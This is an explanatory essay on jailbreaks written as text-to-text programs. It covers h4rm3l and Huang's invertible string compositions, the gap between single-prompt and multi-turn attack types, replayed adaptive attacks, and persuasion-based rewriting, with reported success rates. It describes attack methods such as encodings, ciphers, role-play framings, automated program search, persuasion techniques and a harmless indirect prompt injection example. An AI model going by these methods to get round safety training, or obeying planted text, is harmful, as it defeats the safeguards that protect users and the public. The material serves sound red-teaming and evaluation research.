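# Jailbreaks that stateless string-transformation languages cannot express

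## Jailbreaks written as functions from text to text

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and many also filter the models' inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input or interaction that gets a model to do something this training or these filters should prevent. The target is the model or system under attack. Much of the research assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker can send messages to the target and read its replies but cannot see its weights (the numbers set in training) or its internal activity.

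Some researchers write jailbreaks as small programs. Each program takes the text of a request that the target model should refuse and returns another text, which the attacker sends instead. One step might translate the request, another might encode its letters, and another might place it in a fictional scene. Researchers can store these programs, run them against many models and search automatically for new ones. One such language, according to its designers, covers every black-box attack. If it doesn't, a model can pass a test built from these programs and still be vulnerable to attacks that they cannot express.

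### The changed prompt

The definition behind this work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). It starts with a prompt P that asks for something the model has learned to avoid; a mild example is asking which tools would cut down a stop sign. A jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting a modified prompt P′. The attacker works through a chat interface and may not change the message history or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer places before the conversation), but may try several variations of P and use the responses to choose P′. The definition therefore specifies that the target finally receives one rewritten prompt, but leaves open how the attacker arrives at it. Wei and colleagues also tested one attack that worked through the system prompt, and noted that it was outside their threat model.

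The model's response to P′ gets one of three labels, which determine whether the jailbreak succeeded. "Good Bot" means the model refused. "Bad Bot" means it gave an on-topic response to the original P. "Unclear" covers everything else, including cases where the model could not make sense of P′ or answered some other question. The labels do not depend on whether the answer is accurate or useful.

Programs became attractive because simple attacks proved more effective in combination. Wei and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 using 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Encoding the request and the reply in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, succeeded on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 25% and 16%, and dictating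 an agreeable opening for the reply succeeded on 22% and 0%. Combining all three attacks raised the rates to 56% and 66%, and a longer combination that added demands about style and format reached 94% and 81%. These models date from early 2023, so the figures are now only of historical interest. The pattern suggested that a few simple tricks could yield a very large number of attacks, some of them much stronger than their parts.

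### The h4rm3l language

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, turns that observation into a programming language. It separates the jailbreak prompt, which is one particular text, from the jailbreak attack, which is a function that can be applied to any request. If x is the request and p is the program, the target receives the text p(x). In Wei and colleagues' terms, x is P and p(x) is P′.

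The basic pieces are string transformations, functions that take one text and return one text ("string" is the programmer's word for a sequence of characters). A primitive is a string transformation that the language supplies ready-made, and most primitives have parameters that the programmer sets, such as the share of letters to delete or the language to translate into. Doumbouya and colleagues call these objects decorators, after a pattern in software design, and chain them with an operation named "then":

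$$D_1(\theta_1)\texttt{.then}(D_2(\theta_2))\ldots\texttt{.then}(D_n(\theta_n))$$

Each D is a primitive, and each θ stands for its parameters. Each primitive's output becomes the next one's input, so the whole chain is also a function from one text to one text.

One primitive reverses the order of the words in a sentence. Another makes the letters alternate between upper and lower case, starting with a capital and skipping the spaces. Given the harmless sentence "Water the plants on Tuesday", reversal produces "Tuesday on plants the Water", and alternation then produces "TuEsDaY oN pLaNtS tHe WaTeR". The order of the steps matters, because alternation followed by reversal produces "TuEsDaY On PlAnTs tHe WaTeR", where the letters of "on" and "plants" have the opposite case. Neither step uses the sentence's meaning or depends on any earlier sentence. Functions of this kind are stateless, meaning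 that their output depends only on the present input and on settings fixed in advance.

The library that Doumbouya and colleagues supply also has primitives that encode a text, drop or corrupt characters at random, insert irrelevant words, split the request into pieces, ask for an unusual output format, or set up a character for the target to play. Some primitives call an auxiliary model, a language model other than the target that the attacker uses to write or rewrite text. The translation primitive does this, as does one that rephrases the request persuasively. Random steps use a random-number generator with a fixed seed, so a freshly loaded copy of the program makes the same choices in the same order.

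Two primitives are generic. One adds any chosen text before and after the request, which is enough to reproduce the many published jailbreaks that consist of a template with a gap for the request. The other takes the source code of a Python function and runs it on the request. h4rm3l programs are themselves Python expressions, and because Python is a general-purpose language, this second primitive removes any practical limit on the computation a step can perform. The specialised primitives are still useful, because the automatic search described below found much weaker attacks when it had only the two generic ones.

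### Scoring a program

To compare programs one needs a number, and the usual one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack succeeds. For a program p, Doumbouya and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{I}}\big[\,H(x, LM(p(x)))\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a distribution over requests that the target should refuse, and x is one request drawn from it. LM is the target, so LM(p(x)) is its reply to the transformed text. H is the judge, a person or model that returns 1 if the response counts as a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests. In practice, the ASR is the percentage of requests in a finite sample for which the jailbreak succeeds.

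The judge in the formula compares the reply with the original request, x, not with p(x), the text that the target read. This matters because a transformation can change a request's meaning. If random deletions turn a request about one thing into a request about another, a full answer to the garbled version does not count as a successful jailbreak.

Doumbouya and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, with Wei and colleagues' three labels, and counted only "Bad Bot" as a success. Because a reply may also be encoded, they gave the judge the original request, the program, the transformed request and the reply, and asked it to decode any harmful content it found. To check the judge, seven people labelled 122 responses, and the researchers took the consensus as the truth. The judge agreed with the consensus on 78% of responses, compared with 93% for individual human annotators. Of the responses that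 the judge called harmful, 72% were harmful by consensus, and the judge caught 76% of all the responses that were harmful by consensus. The researchers also counted a reply as harmful if the model showed any intention to comply, even where, as in one of their own examples, it promised malicious software and delivered no code. Their success rates therefore measure how often a program got past the model's refusal more than how often an attacker would have obtained something usable.

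### Searching for programs

Once programs can be scored, finding a good jailbreak means searching the programs that the language allows for those with a high ASR on a given target. Doumbouya and colleagues used an auxiliary model to write the programs. In each round, their software, which they call a synthesizer, picks 15 example programs from a pool and prompts the auxiliary model for 20 new ones in the same language. It discards those that do not run, tries each of the rest on five harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and has the judge score the replies. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool and can serve as examples later. The pool started with 22 attacks, 17 from the published literature and 5 that the researchers wrote.

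They tried three ways of picking the examples. The simplest picks at random. Another prefers programs whose "offspring", the proposals written when they served as examples, have scored well. The third, which worked best on average, prefers programs that have scored well themselves. It gives each example a weight drawn from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1:

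$$\mathrm{Beta}(\lambda t s,\ \lambda t (1-s))$$

where s is the example's estimated ASR, t the number of the round and λ a constant. The mean of this distribution is s, and its variance works out to s(1−s)/(λt+1), which shrinks as the rounds go by. Early on the weights scatter widely and weak programs get a chance; later the weights settle close to the measured scores and the strong programs dominate. With GPT-4o as the target, the 20 best programs averaged an ASR above 80% by the tenth round.

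The search thus adapts to the target's behaviour from round to round. A finished program, however, contains only the instructions that the auxiliary model wrote, and it processes each new request without using the target's earlier replies.

### What the search found in 2024

The targets were six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3. Each of the six main runs took 25 to 34 hours. Across all their experiments, Doumbouya and colleagues collected 15,891 new programs and counted 2,656 of them as successful, meaning they had an estimated attack success rate of at least 40%.

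The *h4rm3l* project page confirms that each success rate was estimated from five requests, so 40% means two successes out of five. A program with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at least twice about a quarter of the time by luck, and a judge with 78% accuracy adds further errors. The search produced many promising candidates, but these results don't establish that all 2,656 are reliable jailbreaks.

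The benchmark results are more reliable because the researchers tested each program on 50 requests. The best ASR was 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on the larger Llama 3 model, 88% on GPT-3.5, 82% on Claude 3 Haiku, 74% on the smaller Llama 3 and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. The 94% is 47 requests out of 50, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 84% to 98%, not counting errors by the judge. The two Claude figures are not comparable with the rest because Anthropic noticed the stream of harmful output and put extra safety filters on the researchers' account, which were active during the benchmark. The best of the older attacks in the comparison had an ASR 50 percentage points lower on GPT-4o and 42 points lower on Claude 3 Sonnet.

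Success on one model predicted little about success on another. One program scored 94% on GPT-4o and 90% on GPT-3.5, but only 40% on Claude 3 Sonnet, and it failed on every request with the larger Llama 3. Doumbouya and colleagues conclude that a thorough safety test needs a separate search for each target model.

### Transformations that can be undone

A stricter version of the idea appeared the same year. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, admits only transformations that are deterministic and invertible. Deterministic means that the same input always gives the same output. Invertible means that for each transformation f there is another, f⁻¹, that restores the original text:

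$$f^{-1}(f(s)) = s$$

The rule tolerates small differences, such as lost capitals, that leave the content alone. A chain of such steps can then run backwards, last step first. If g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s))), then

$$g^{-1}(s) = f_1^{-1}(f_2^{-1}(f_3^{-1}(s)))$$

The sentence about the plants can be recovered by putting "TuEsDaY oN pLaNtS tHe WaTeR" into lower case and reversing the word order, which gives "water the plants on tuesday". Many h4rm3l programs, such as those that delete letters at random or replace each word with a rarer synonym, have no unique inverse.

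Huang works with 20 transformations, among them reversals, simple ciphers, Morse code, alternating case, and wrappers that present the text as data or code. The attacker can encode the request, ask the target to encode its answer, or do both with different codes. Because the transformations are invertible, a program can then decode the answer exactly, without a person or a model guessing at it. In h4rm3l, the judge has to decode the answer as part of its judgement. Requiring invertibility makes the language much smaller, since it excludes paraphrase and anything else that loses information.

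The target model has to be able to read the composed code, so Huang's prompts first teach the code by encoding a harmless sample sentence step by step. The attack draws several random compositions for each request and counts as successful on that request if at least one works. With 25 draws per request, it succeeded on 83.8% of the 320 requests in the HarmBench test set against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.2% against Claude 3 Opus and 88.1% against GPT-4o.

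These percentages measure something different from the h4rm3l figures. An ASR of 94% in the h4rm3l benchmark means that one program worked on nearly every request. Huang's rates are for 25 attempts per request, and the rates for a single attempt were low. If each attempt succeeded 8% of the time, independently of the others, 25 attempts would break about 88% of requests. Repeated attempts could also inflate the rates by giving the judge, GPT-4o-mini, more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of failed attempts, again independently, would report around 40% of requests as broken even if no attempt had worked. The result still shows that random recombination, without any learning, found many weaknesses in the models of 2024.

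When Huang tried the 20 transformations one at a time, most had unimpressive success rates. Together they got far more requests through than the best one did alone, because different transformations worked on different requests. Training a model against one transformation would therefore have given little protection against another.

### Why researchers use the form

A h4rm3l program shows which steps an attack takes and in what order, whereas a finished jailbreak prompt mixes the attack with the request. Because the program is separate from the request, the same attack can run on new requests, on new models, and with a defence switched on or off. Doumbouya and colleagues tested a defence this way, putting a second model in front of the target to rewrite each incoming prompt in plain terms. With this defence, the success rate of an attack based on writing style fell from 92% to 26% on GPT-3.5.

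Recombining primitives lets this form express a wide range of jailbreaks. The h4rm3l search produced programs built on Morse code, Pig Latin and a letter-rotation cipher, though none of these appeared in its starting examples, and programs with more primitives generally had higher success rates. This approach is limited by the target's ability to understand the transformed text. When Wei and colleagues sent Base64 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91% of the outcomes were "Unclear", mostly because the model could not follow the encoding.

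Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) still use this approach in *AI Security Leaderboard*, where they tested commercial models for the research organisation FAR.AI with 67 building blocks that allow more than 100 million distinct combinations. They permit at most one encoding or media conversion in each combination, because chaining them tends to produce prompts that the model cannot parse. This is compatible with the h4rm3l finding about longer programs, where many of the added primitives were framings and instructions rather than further layers of encoding. The building blocks also go beyond string transformations, since some write to the system prompt, invent earlier turns of the conversation or send a scripted follow-up.

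Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of serious misuse. In July 2026, the random combinations yielded 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's yielded 385 and 231. Neither set yielded any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The judging was stricter than in the 2024 work, since a response had to comply, stay on the attacker's goal and contain enough of the specific harmful content. The automated verdict matched human labels on 89.0% of examples. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

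Doumbouya and colleagues write that their language "includes all string transformations, and hence all blackbox attacks". In describing its generic Python primitive, they add that this component alone is enough to make the language complete. The argument requires that the primitive can carry out any transformation of one text into another, and that every black-box jailbreak is a function from a string to a string. They state the second premise outright in their specification of the language.

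## What it means for such a language to be unable to express an attack

The completeness claim for h4rm3l is a short deduction, and it is easier to test with its steps written out:

1. Every black-box jailbreak replaces the request with a modified prompt.
2. Every such replacement turns one string into another.
3. h4rm3l contains every string transformation that a computer can carry out.

If all three statements are true, h4rm3l can express every black-box jailbreak. If one is false, it may be unable to express some attacks, and the false statement indicates which ones.

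### Testing the coverage argument

The statement about computation holds. The generic primitive that Doumbouya and colleagues supply runs arbitrary Python, and given enough time and memory, Python can carry out any computation. Every computable string transformation therefore has a h4rm3l program. "All string transformations", without the word "computable", would be too strong, because there are more functions from strings to strings than there are programs. This makes no practical difference. A test uses a finite number of requests, and a program can simply store the right output for each. (There is one more tiny gap: the h4rm3l compiler deletes null characters from every output, so no program can send one.)

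Wei and colleagues let the attacker use the target's responses to choose P′, so the request alone does not determine it. Once the attacker has settled on a P′ for each request, the list of pairs is a function that a program can store. But there may be no compact program that can produce a good P′ for a new request without consulting the target. The step from modified prompts to string transformations therefore holds for finished prompts, but it leaves out the procedure that produced them. It also leaves out pictures and sound, unless the bytes of a file count as text.

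The faulty step in the argument is the claim that every black-box jailbreak modifies a prompt. That claim goes back to a definition Wei and colleagues used to set the scope of their study. In their conclusion they list the effectiveness of multi-round interactions among the open questions about black-box jailbreaks, so they did not think such jailbreaks were limited to single prompts. The h4rm3l specification extends their definition to all black-box attacks. Huang makes no such claim, and mentions multi-turn attacks as a separate line of work.

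The narrow definition is still in use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness against jailbreaks, defines the attacker's move as a transformation from prompts to prompts. *Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026) likewise describes black-box attackers as turning a malicious prompt into an adversarial one. Other recent work uses a broader definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, describes jailbreaks along four overlapping axes: token-level optimization, manipulation of a prompt's meaning, multi-turn interaction, and exploitation of an agent's tools. The last two involve more than the wording of one prompt.

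The difference shows up in the formula for a reply. In the h4rm3l score, the target's reply is LM(p(x)), which depends on one text. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, uses

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where M is the target, q_t is the attacker's message at turn t, and H_{t−1} is the dialogue history, meaning all the earlier messages and replies. At the first turn the history is empty and the two formulas agree. From the second turn on, the newest message is only part of what the target reads.

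In a multi-turn attack, the attacker writes only part of the text that the target reads. A language model receives its conversation as a single string, with the old messages and replies laid end to end, and *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly writes the reply as a function of the history joined to the new prompt. But the target wrote the earlier replies in that string, and the deployer may have written a system prompt. Some programming interfaces let the caller submit an invented history. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an attack that optimizes such fabricated dialogue, and notes that it does not work against ordinary web chatbots because their users cannot forge the model's earlier replies. An attacker can always paste an imitation dialogue into one message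 (a form of flattening), but the target need not treat it like a real one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the history matters by keeping the final query fixed and changing what came before it. The target complied less when they shuffled the same scenes, cut the history short or inserted a refusal. Keeping the last two scenes worked less well than keeping only the last one, so more history is not always better for the attacker. In another experiment, on Llama 3 8B, they removed the accumulated history and sent repeated single-turn queries. The share of requests on which the model eventually failed fell from 94% to about 70%, so the history helped the attacker, but most of these requests did not need it.

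### Four ways for an attack to be missing

"The language cannot express this attack" might mean any of four things, and each has a different remedy.

A language may be unable to express an attack because the attack has the wrong type. A program's type specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. A h4rm3l program takes one text and returns one text, so it cannot send the target a second message, however elaborate its code. Python's generality does not remove this limit, because it only affects what the program can compute from its input, and the input cannot include a reply the target has not yet written.

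This limit comes more from the way the software runs a program than from the program itself. Because a chat transcript is also text, someone could give a h4rm3l program the transcript so far, send its output as the next message, add the target's reply to the transcript, and run the program again. They could then use the generic Python primitive to conduct a multi-turn attack without changing the language. The missing part is the loop, which the formula LM(p(x)) does not contain. A program could also return five messages as a list, but the target would receive the list as one message unless other software split it up.

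An attack may instead have the right type but break one of the language's own rules. Huang's language requires transformations to be invertible, which excludes any that turns different requests into the same string. For example, shortening the last word of a sentence to its first letter turns both "Water the plants on Tuesday" and "Water the plants on Thursday" into "Water the plants on T", and no inverse can recover both originals. h4rm3l accepts such transformations, so their absence from Huang's language is a design choice.

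In practice the rule is a little looser than it appears. Huang's example of a chain of transformations begins with translation into German, and translating back seldom restores the exact wording, though translation is not among the 20 transformations the attack uses. The FAR.AI researchers' limit on encodings is a similar rule.

Such a language can express other attacks only because a primitive can call something outside the program. The h4rm3l software gives each Python function the prompt, a way to query an auxiliary model, and a random-number generator. Whether the result is still stateless depends on what the function calls.

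An auxiliary model with fixed weights, no memory and no randomness is a very large function, so calling it leaves the program stateless, although the program stops working if the provider withdraws the model. But by default, h4rm3l queries the auxiliary model at temperature 1, where the model chooses its words partly at random. The program's seed controls only the program's own random choices, so the same request can produce a different prompt each time. The random-number generator also carries a small amount of state. The software creates the generator when it loads the program, and each draw advances it, so the random choices for one request depend on how many draws earlier requests made.

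Calling the target itself is a much larger step. Since the Python code can use any library, it could open a connection to the target, hold a ten-turn conversation, and only then return a text. It would still be a function that takes a string and returns a string. None of the primitives that Doumbouya and colleagues supply works this way, but the generic primitive allows it. If such functions counted as part of the language, it would cover any attack that someone can automate, and the coverage claim would be true but uninformative. The programs would also be much less useful, because the same program would send different messages to different targets, and to the same target after an update. The scores would be unreliable too, because the judge reads only the target's reply to the returned text, so an attack that had already succeeded in the conversation inside the function could count as a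 failure.

Finally, a language may contain an attack that the search never finds. Doumbouya and colleagues tested this by removing the specialised primitives, leaving only the two generic ones, and rewriting the starting examples in this reduced language. Every specialised primitive is a piece of Python, so the reduced language could still express any attack the full one could. With GPT-4o as the target, the average ASR of the 20 best programs was still below 70% after 80 rounds in the reduced language, but had passed 80% by the tenth round in the full language.

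Testing the ten best programs from each search on 50 requests instead of five widened the gap. The programs in the full language succeeded on 68% to 92% of requests, while most of those in the reduced language succeeded on only 16% to 42%. Part of the drop is a selection effect, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors programs that were lucky on the original requests, and that luck does not carry over to new ones. The much worse results in the reduced language suggest that its search had found few strong programs.

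Notation probably explains much of this. One attack in the paper takes four chained names in the full language and about forty lines in the reduced one. The auxiliary model has to write each program as text, and a short name indicates what a step is for. Doumbouya and colleagues suspect that the names alone matter, and guess that the search would do worse if they renamed their role-playing primitive after what it literally does, which is to add text at either end. Chance also matters, since the program with 94% on GPT-4o came from the simplest search, which picks its examples at random and did worse on average than the others. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a language cannot express an attack.

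### A ladder of attack types

Of these four cases, only the wrong type would remain even with a better search, looser rules and more powerful primitives (short of the loophole). Writing down what the attacker chooses in each attack helps show which ones have the wrong type. Let S be the set of all texts, x the attacker's request, R the set of possible random draws, and H the set of possible dialogue histories.

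| Attack type | What the attacker chooses | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Single transformation | one message, computed from the request | p: S → S |
| Randomised transformation | one message, computed from the request and some random draws | p: S × R → S |
| Fixed sequence | n messages, all chosen before the conversation starts | s: S → Sⁿ |
| Policy | the next message, chosen after reading the history | π: S × H → S |
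| Split task | k smaller requests for separate conversations, and a way to combine the k answers | d: S → Sᵏ and g: Sᵏ → S |
| Planted text | a text that the target reads while working for someone else | w: S → S, where another person writes the user's message |

Both h4rm3l and Huang's language were built to describe a single transformation. A randomised transformation still sends one message and uses no information from the target. Huang's attack makes 25 independent draws, each a separate one-message conversation. The attacker has to check whether any of them worked, but a failure on one draw does not change the next. In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) similarly do not class an attack as branching if it only generates several independent prompts.

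A fixed sequence is an open-loop attack. The attacker writes all the messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the target replies. The target still reacts to its own earlier replies, since they are in the history. In a harmless example, the first message asks for a list of garden plants and the second is "Now put the third one in a limerick." The meaning of "the third one" depends on the list the target wrote, but the attacker never needs to read that list.

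A policy is a closed-loop attack, meaning that it chooses each message based on the target's earlier replies. If the third plant is hard to rhyme, a policy can ask for the fourth. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* makes the same distinction between multi-turn strategies fixed before the interaction and those generated from the target's responses. *MT-JailBench* adds that policies differ in how they use feedback from earlier turns, so two policies might send the same opening message but respond differently to a refusal. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues let the next query depend on more than one conversation, so an attacker who runs several in parallel can use what it learned in one conversation in another.

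If random draws are allowed throughout, each type so far includes the ones before it. A single transformation is a randomised one whose output does not depend on the random draws, and also a sequence of length one. A fixed sequence is a policy that does not depend on the replies. The remaining two types do not continue this order of inclusion, because they add something other than memory.

In a split task, the attacker divides the goal, sends the pieces to separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere. Suppose someone wants a two-verse song from a target that will write only one verse per conversation. They get the first verse from one conversation and the second from another, then copy both onto a sheet of paper. Each message can be a simple string transformation of the original request, but no single reply contains the whole song, so a judge who reads the replies one at a time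 won't find it. The h4rm3l formula does not include the function g that puts the verses together. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues include such a step, which extracts a final output from all the conversations before the judge scores it.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the target reads through a tool, such as a web page or a document. For example, a recipe page might contain a line asking any AI assistant to answer in rhyme, so that a user who doesn't know about the line asks for a summary of the recipe and gets it in verse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes the attack as one that hijacks a model during an ongoing session without any explicit turn by the attacker. An ordinary string transformation may well have produced the planted line, but the attacker controls neither the user's message nor when the target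 reads the page. The harm may also lie in what the target does with its tools rather than in its reply. Greshake and colleagues described this attack in 2023, in a paper that Doumbouya and colleagues cite as their source for Base64 encoding.

The signatures show only what information reaches the attacker, and when. They do not show how dangerous an attack is or how often it works. A string transformation alone can beat a policy on a particular target, and many do.

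### A target that asks for a code

A toy target makes the difference between these types exact. Suppose a chatbot answers the first message in any conversation with a random four-digit code, from 0000 to 9999. If the second message is exactly that code, the chatbot gives a library's opening hours. Otherwise it ends the conversation.

An attack that sends one message succeeds with probability 0, because the reply to a first message is always a code, never the opening hours. This is true no matter how powerful the program that writes the message is.

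A fixed sequence of two messages does slightly better. The first can be anything, and the second is a guess. The attacker chose the guess before the chatbot drew the code, so the two are independent. Choosing the guess at random does not help either. If the attacker guesses g with probability P(g), the chance of success is

$$\sum_{g} P(g)\cdot\frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

because the probabilities P(g) add up to 1. An attacker who starts new conversations and tries again would need about 6,930 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

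A policy that copies the four digits from the chatbot's reply succeeds with probability 1. It needs almost no computation, and its only advantage over the fixed sequence is that it reads the reply before writing the second message. A longer code makes the fixed sequence's chance of success arbitrarily small. With twelve digits, that chance is one in a trillion, while the policy still always succeeds.

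An attacker can sometimes make up for not reading the replies by sending enough text, if the target's rules allow it. If the chatbot accepted any message that contained the code, a fixed second message listing all 10,000 codes would always work. If it kept the same code and allowed unlimited guesses, a sequence of 10,001 messages would also work.

The example proves that there can be an attack that no string transformation can replace. It does not model how language models refuse. A real target has no code to check and often gives similar replies to similar messages, so an attacker can guess roughly what the next reply will be. The more predictable the replies are, the less the attacker gains from reading them.

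### Storing an adaptive attack in advance

Adapting to the target's replies gives an attacker no advantage when those replies are fully predictable. If the target is deterministic, so that the same history and message always produce the same reply, and the attacker knows exactly how it behaves, then for every successful policy there is a fixed sequence of messages that also succeeds.

The proof is to run the policy once and write down what it sends. Call the policy π and the target T. For a request x, the conversation goes

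$$m_1=\pi(x),\quad r_1=T(m_1),\quad m_2=\pi(x,m_1,r_1),\quad r_2=T(m_1,r_1,m_2),\ \ldots$$

until the attack succeeds at some message m_n. Store m_1 to m_n and discard the policy. Now send the stored messages in a new conversation. The first message is the same as before, so the first reply is r_1 again. The history before the second message is then the same as before, so the second reply is r_2, and so on up to the last. The fixed sequence gets the same final reply as the policy did. If the policy makes random choices, the attacker stores the messages from a run that succeeded.

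Repeating this for each request in a test gives a lookup table that maps each request to a list of messages. The table is a function s: S → Sⁿ (shorter lists can be padded with messages sent after the attack has succeeded), so it has the type of a fixed sequence. An attacker who can simulate the target does not need to store the table, because a program can work out the messages for any new request before contacting the real target. Complexity theorists use the same argument to show that interaction adds nothing to a proof when the verifier is deterministic, because the prover can predict every question and write out the whole exchange beforehand.

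The result is still a sequence, not a single string. Turning it into one message also requires assuming that the target responds to a written-out conversation as it does to a real one, which the lookup argument gives no reason to believe.

When the target's replies are random, the argument no longer guarantees equality. For conversations of a given length, it is always true that

$$\max_{s} P(\text{success}\mid s)\ \le\ \max_{\pi} P(\text{success}\mid \pi)$$

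since a policy may ignore the replies and behave like a fixed sequence. For a deterministic target the two sides are equal. For the library chatbot they are 1/10,000 and 1. Commercial models usually sample their words at random, so they fall somewhere between these cases, and where they fall is a matter for experiment.

The assumption that the target is deterministic guarantees that a successful fixed sequence exists, and the assumption that the attacker knows the target lets the attacker find that sequence without a conversation. Suppose the library chatbot always issues the code 4821, but the attacker does not know this. Any greeting followed by 4821 will work, but an attacker who has to choose a sequence blindly has only one chance in 10,000 of picking the right code. An attacker who can read a single reply learns the code and can reuse it from then on.

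A claim that a string-transformation language covers a set of attacks is worth less if the language only stores them. Someone could use adaptive attacks to find a prompt for each request, add those prompts to the language as a lookup table, and truthfully report that the language contains them all. A tester who needed an attack on a request outside the table would still have to run the adaptive attack again.

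Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how well stored attack messages work when replayed against language models. They took successful conversations from two adaptive attacks. X-Teaming, in which auxiliary models plan and revise the messages, targeted Llama 3.3 70B, and TROJail, which trains a model to write the messages, targeted Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers replayed the attacker's messages word for word in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. They also removed messages from the beginning to find the shortest final portion of the sequence that still scored within a small tolerance of the original.

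On average, about half of the messages were enough. In a larger run with X-Teaming, 111 successful five-turn attacks needed 51% of their messages. The two-turn attacks are the most informative for a language of single prompts. Their shortest sufficient ending is either the last message alone (a ratio of 0.5) or both messages (a ratio of 1). The average ratios of 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail therefore imply that the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively.

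These figures probably make replay look somewhat easier than it is. The ratio is undefined when even the full sequence fails to reach the old score, so the averages do not show how often that happened. Trying several endings also gives each attack several chances to succeed by luck or because the judge makes a mistake. Wei, Lee and Erichson suggest repeating the replays to get more reliable estimates.

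They also warn, "Recovering an attack is different from discovering it." In more than half of the two-turn cases, the final message would have worked on its own, and h4rm3l could store it as the output for that request. But the attacking model wrote it only after reading the target's first reply.

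## Persuasion and other rewriting that depends on meaning

A program can reverse the words of a request or encode its letters without information about the subject. A persuasive version has to give reasons, and good reasons depend on the subject and the reader. A string-transformation language therefore seems unable to express persuasion.

Doumbouya and colleagues count persuasive rephrasing among their string transformations, next to Base64 encoding and translation. One h4rm3l primitive takes a request and the name of a persuasion technique, and returns a reworded request. Persuasion in a single message therefore fits the language's string-to-string type. But an auxiliary model does the rewording, so it is less clear how much of the attack the language itself describes.

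### Forty techniques from social science

The primitive imitates an attack from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The paper groups 40 persuasion techniques, drawn from work in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, into 13 strategies. The techniques include logical appeals and expert endorsements as well as threats and false promises. Each technique has a name, a definition and an example of using it to persuade someone to stop smoking.

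Zeng and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to apply these techniques to harmful requests, but its safety training sometimes interfered. They therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 120 sample rewrites of a single request, three for each technique. The resulting model could still write a persuasive version of a new request when given the name of a technique.

In their first experiment they took 42 requests, three for each of 14 kinds of misuse, and rewrote each one 20 times with every technique, which made 33,600 prompts. They sent the prompts to GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 blocked the requests in their plain form. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of misuse, while threats generally did poorly. Logical appeals worked better on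 requests for unauthorised legal work than on requests for political campaigning, and appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern.

For the second experiment, they trained a new rewriter on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the first, and attacked five models with 50 requests from AdvBench. They tried one technique after another on each request, always in a new conversation, until the judge reported a success. A trial was one pass through all 40 techniques, and they allowed up to ten. The ASR reached 92% on Llama 2 7B, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4. With a limit of three trials, it was 68%, 86% and 88% on those models, and 0% on Claude 1 and Claude 2.

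The number of attempts explains part of these figures, since ten trials allow up to 400 attempts per request. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only 0.63% per attempt would be enough to break 92% of requests. More attempts also give the judge more opportunities to make a mistake. The Claude results offer some reassurance, since the judge gave no reply a 5 in 6,000 attempts per model (three full trials on 50 requests), although a plain refusal is easier to judge than a reply that half complies.

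### Results on newer models

Other researchers soon reused the attack. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) applied five of the techniques to 520 requests. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, lists persuasion as a separate family.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on six open models. It replaced the 40 techniques with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, which include authority, scarcity and reciprocity (the tendency to return favours). An auxiliary model without the usual safety training rewrote each of the 520 AdvBench requests once per principle. For comparison, the paper also tested Zeng and colleagues' logical appeal and PAIR, an older attack in which an auxiliary model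 keeps revising its prompt. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Target | Plain request | Seven principles | Logical appeal | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 85.4 |
| Llama 2 | 1.5 | 27.7 | 31.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 | 20.0 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1 | 30.4 | 33.9 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
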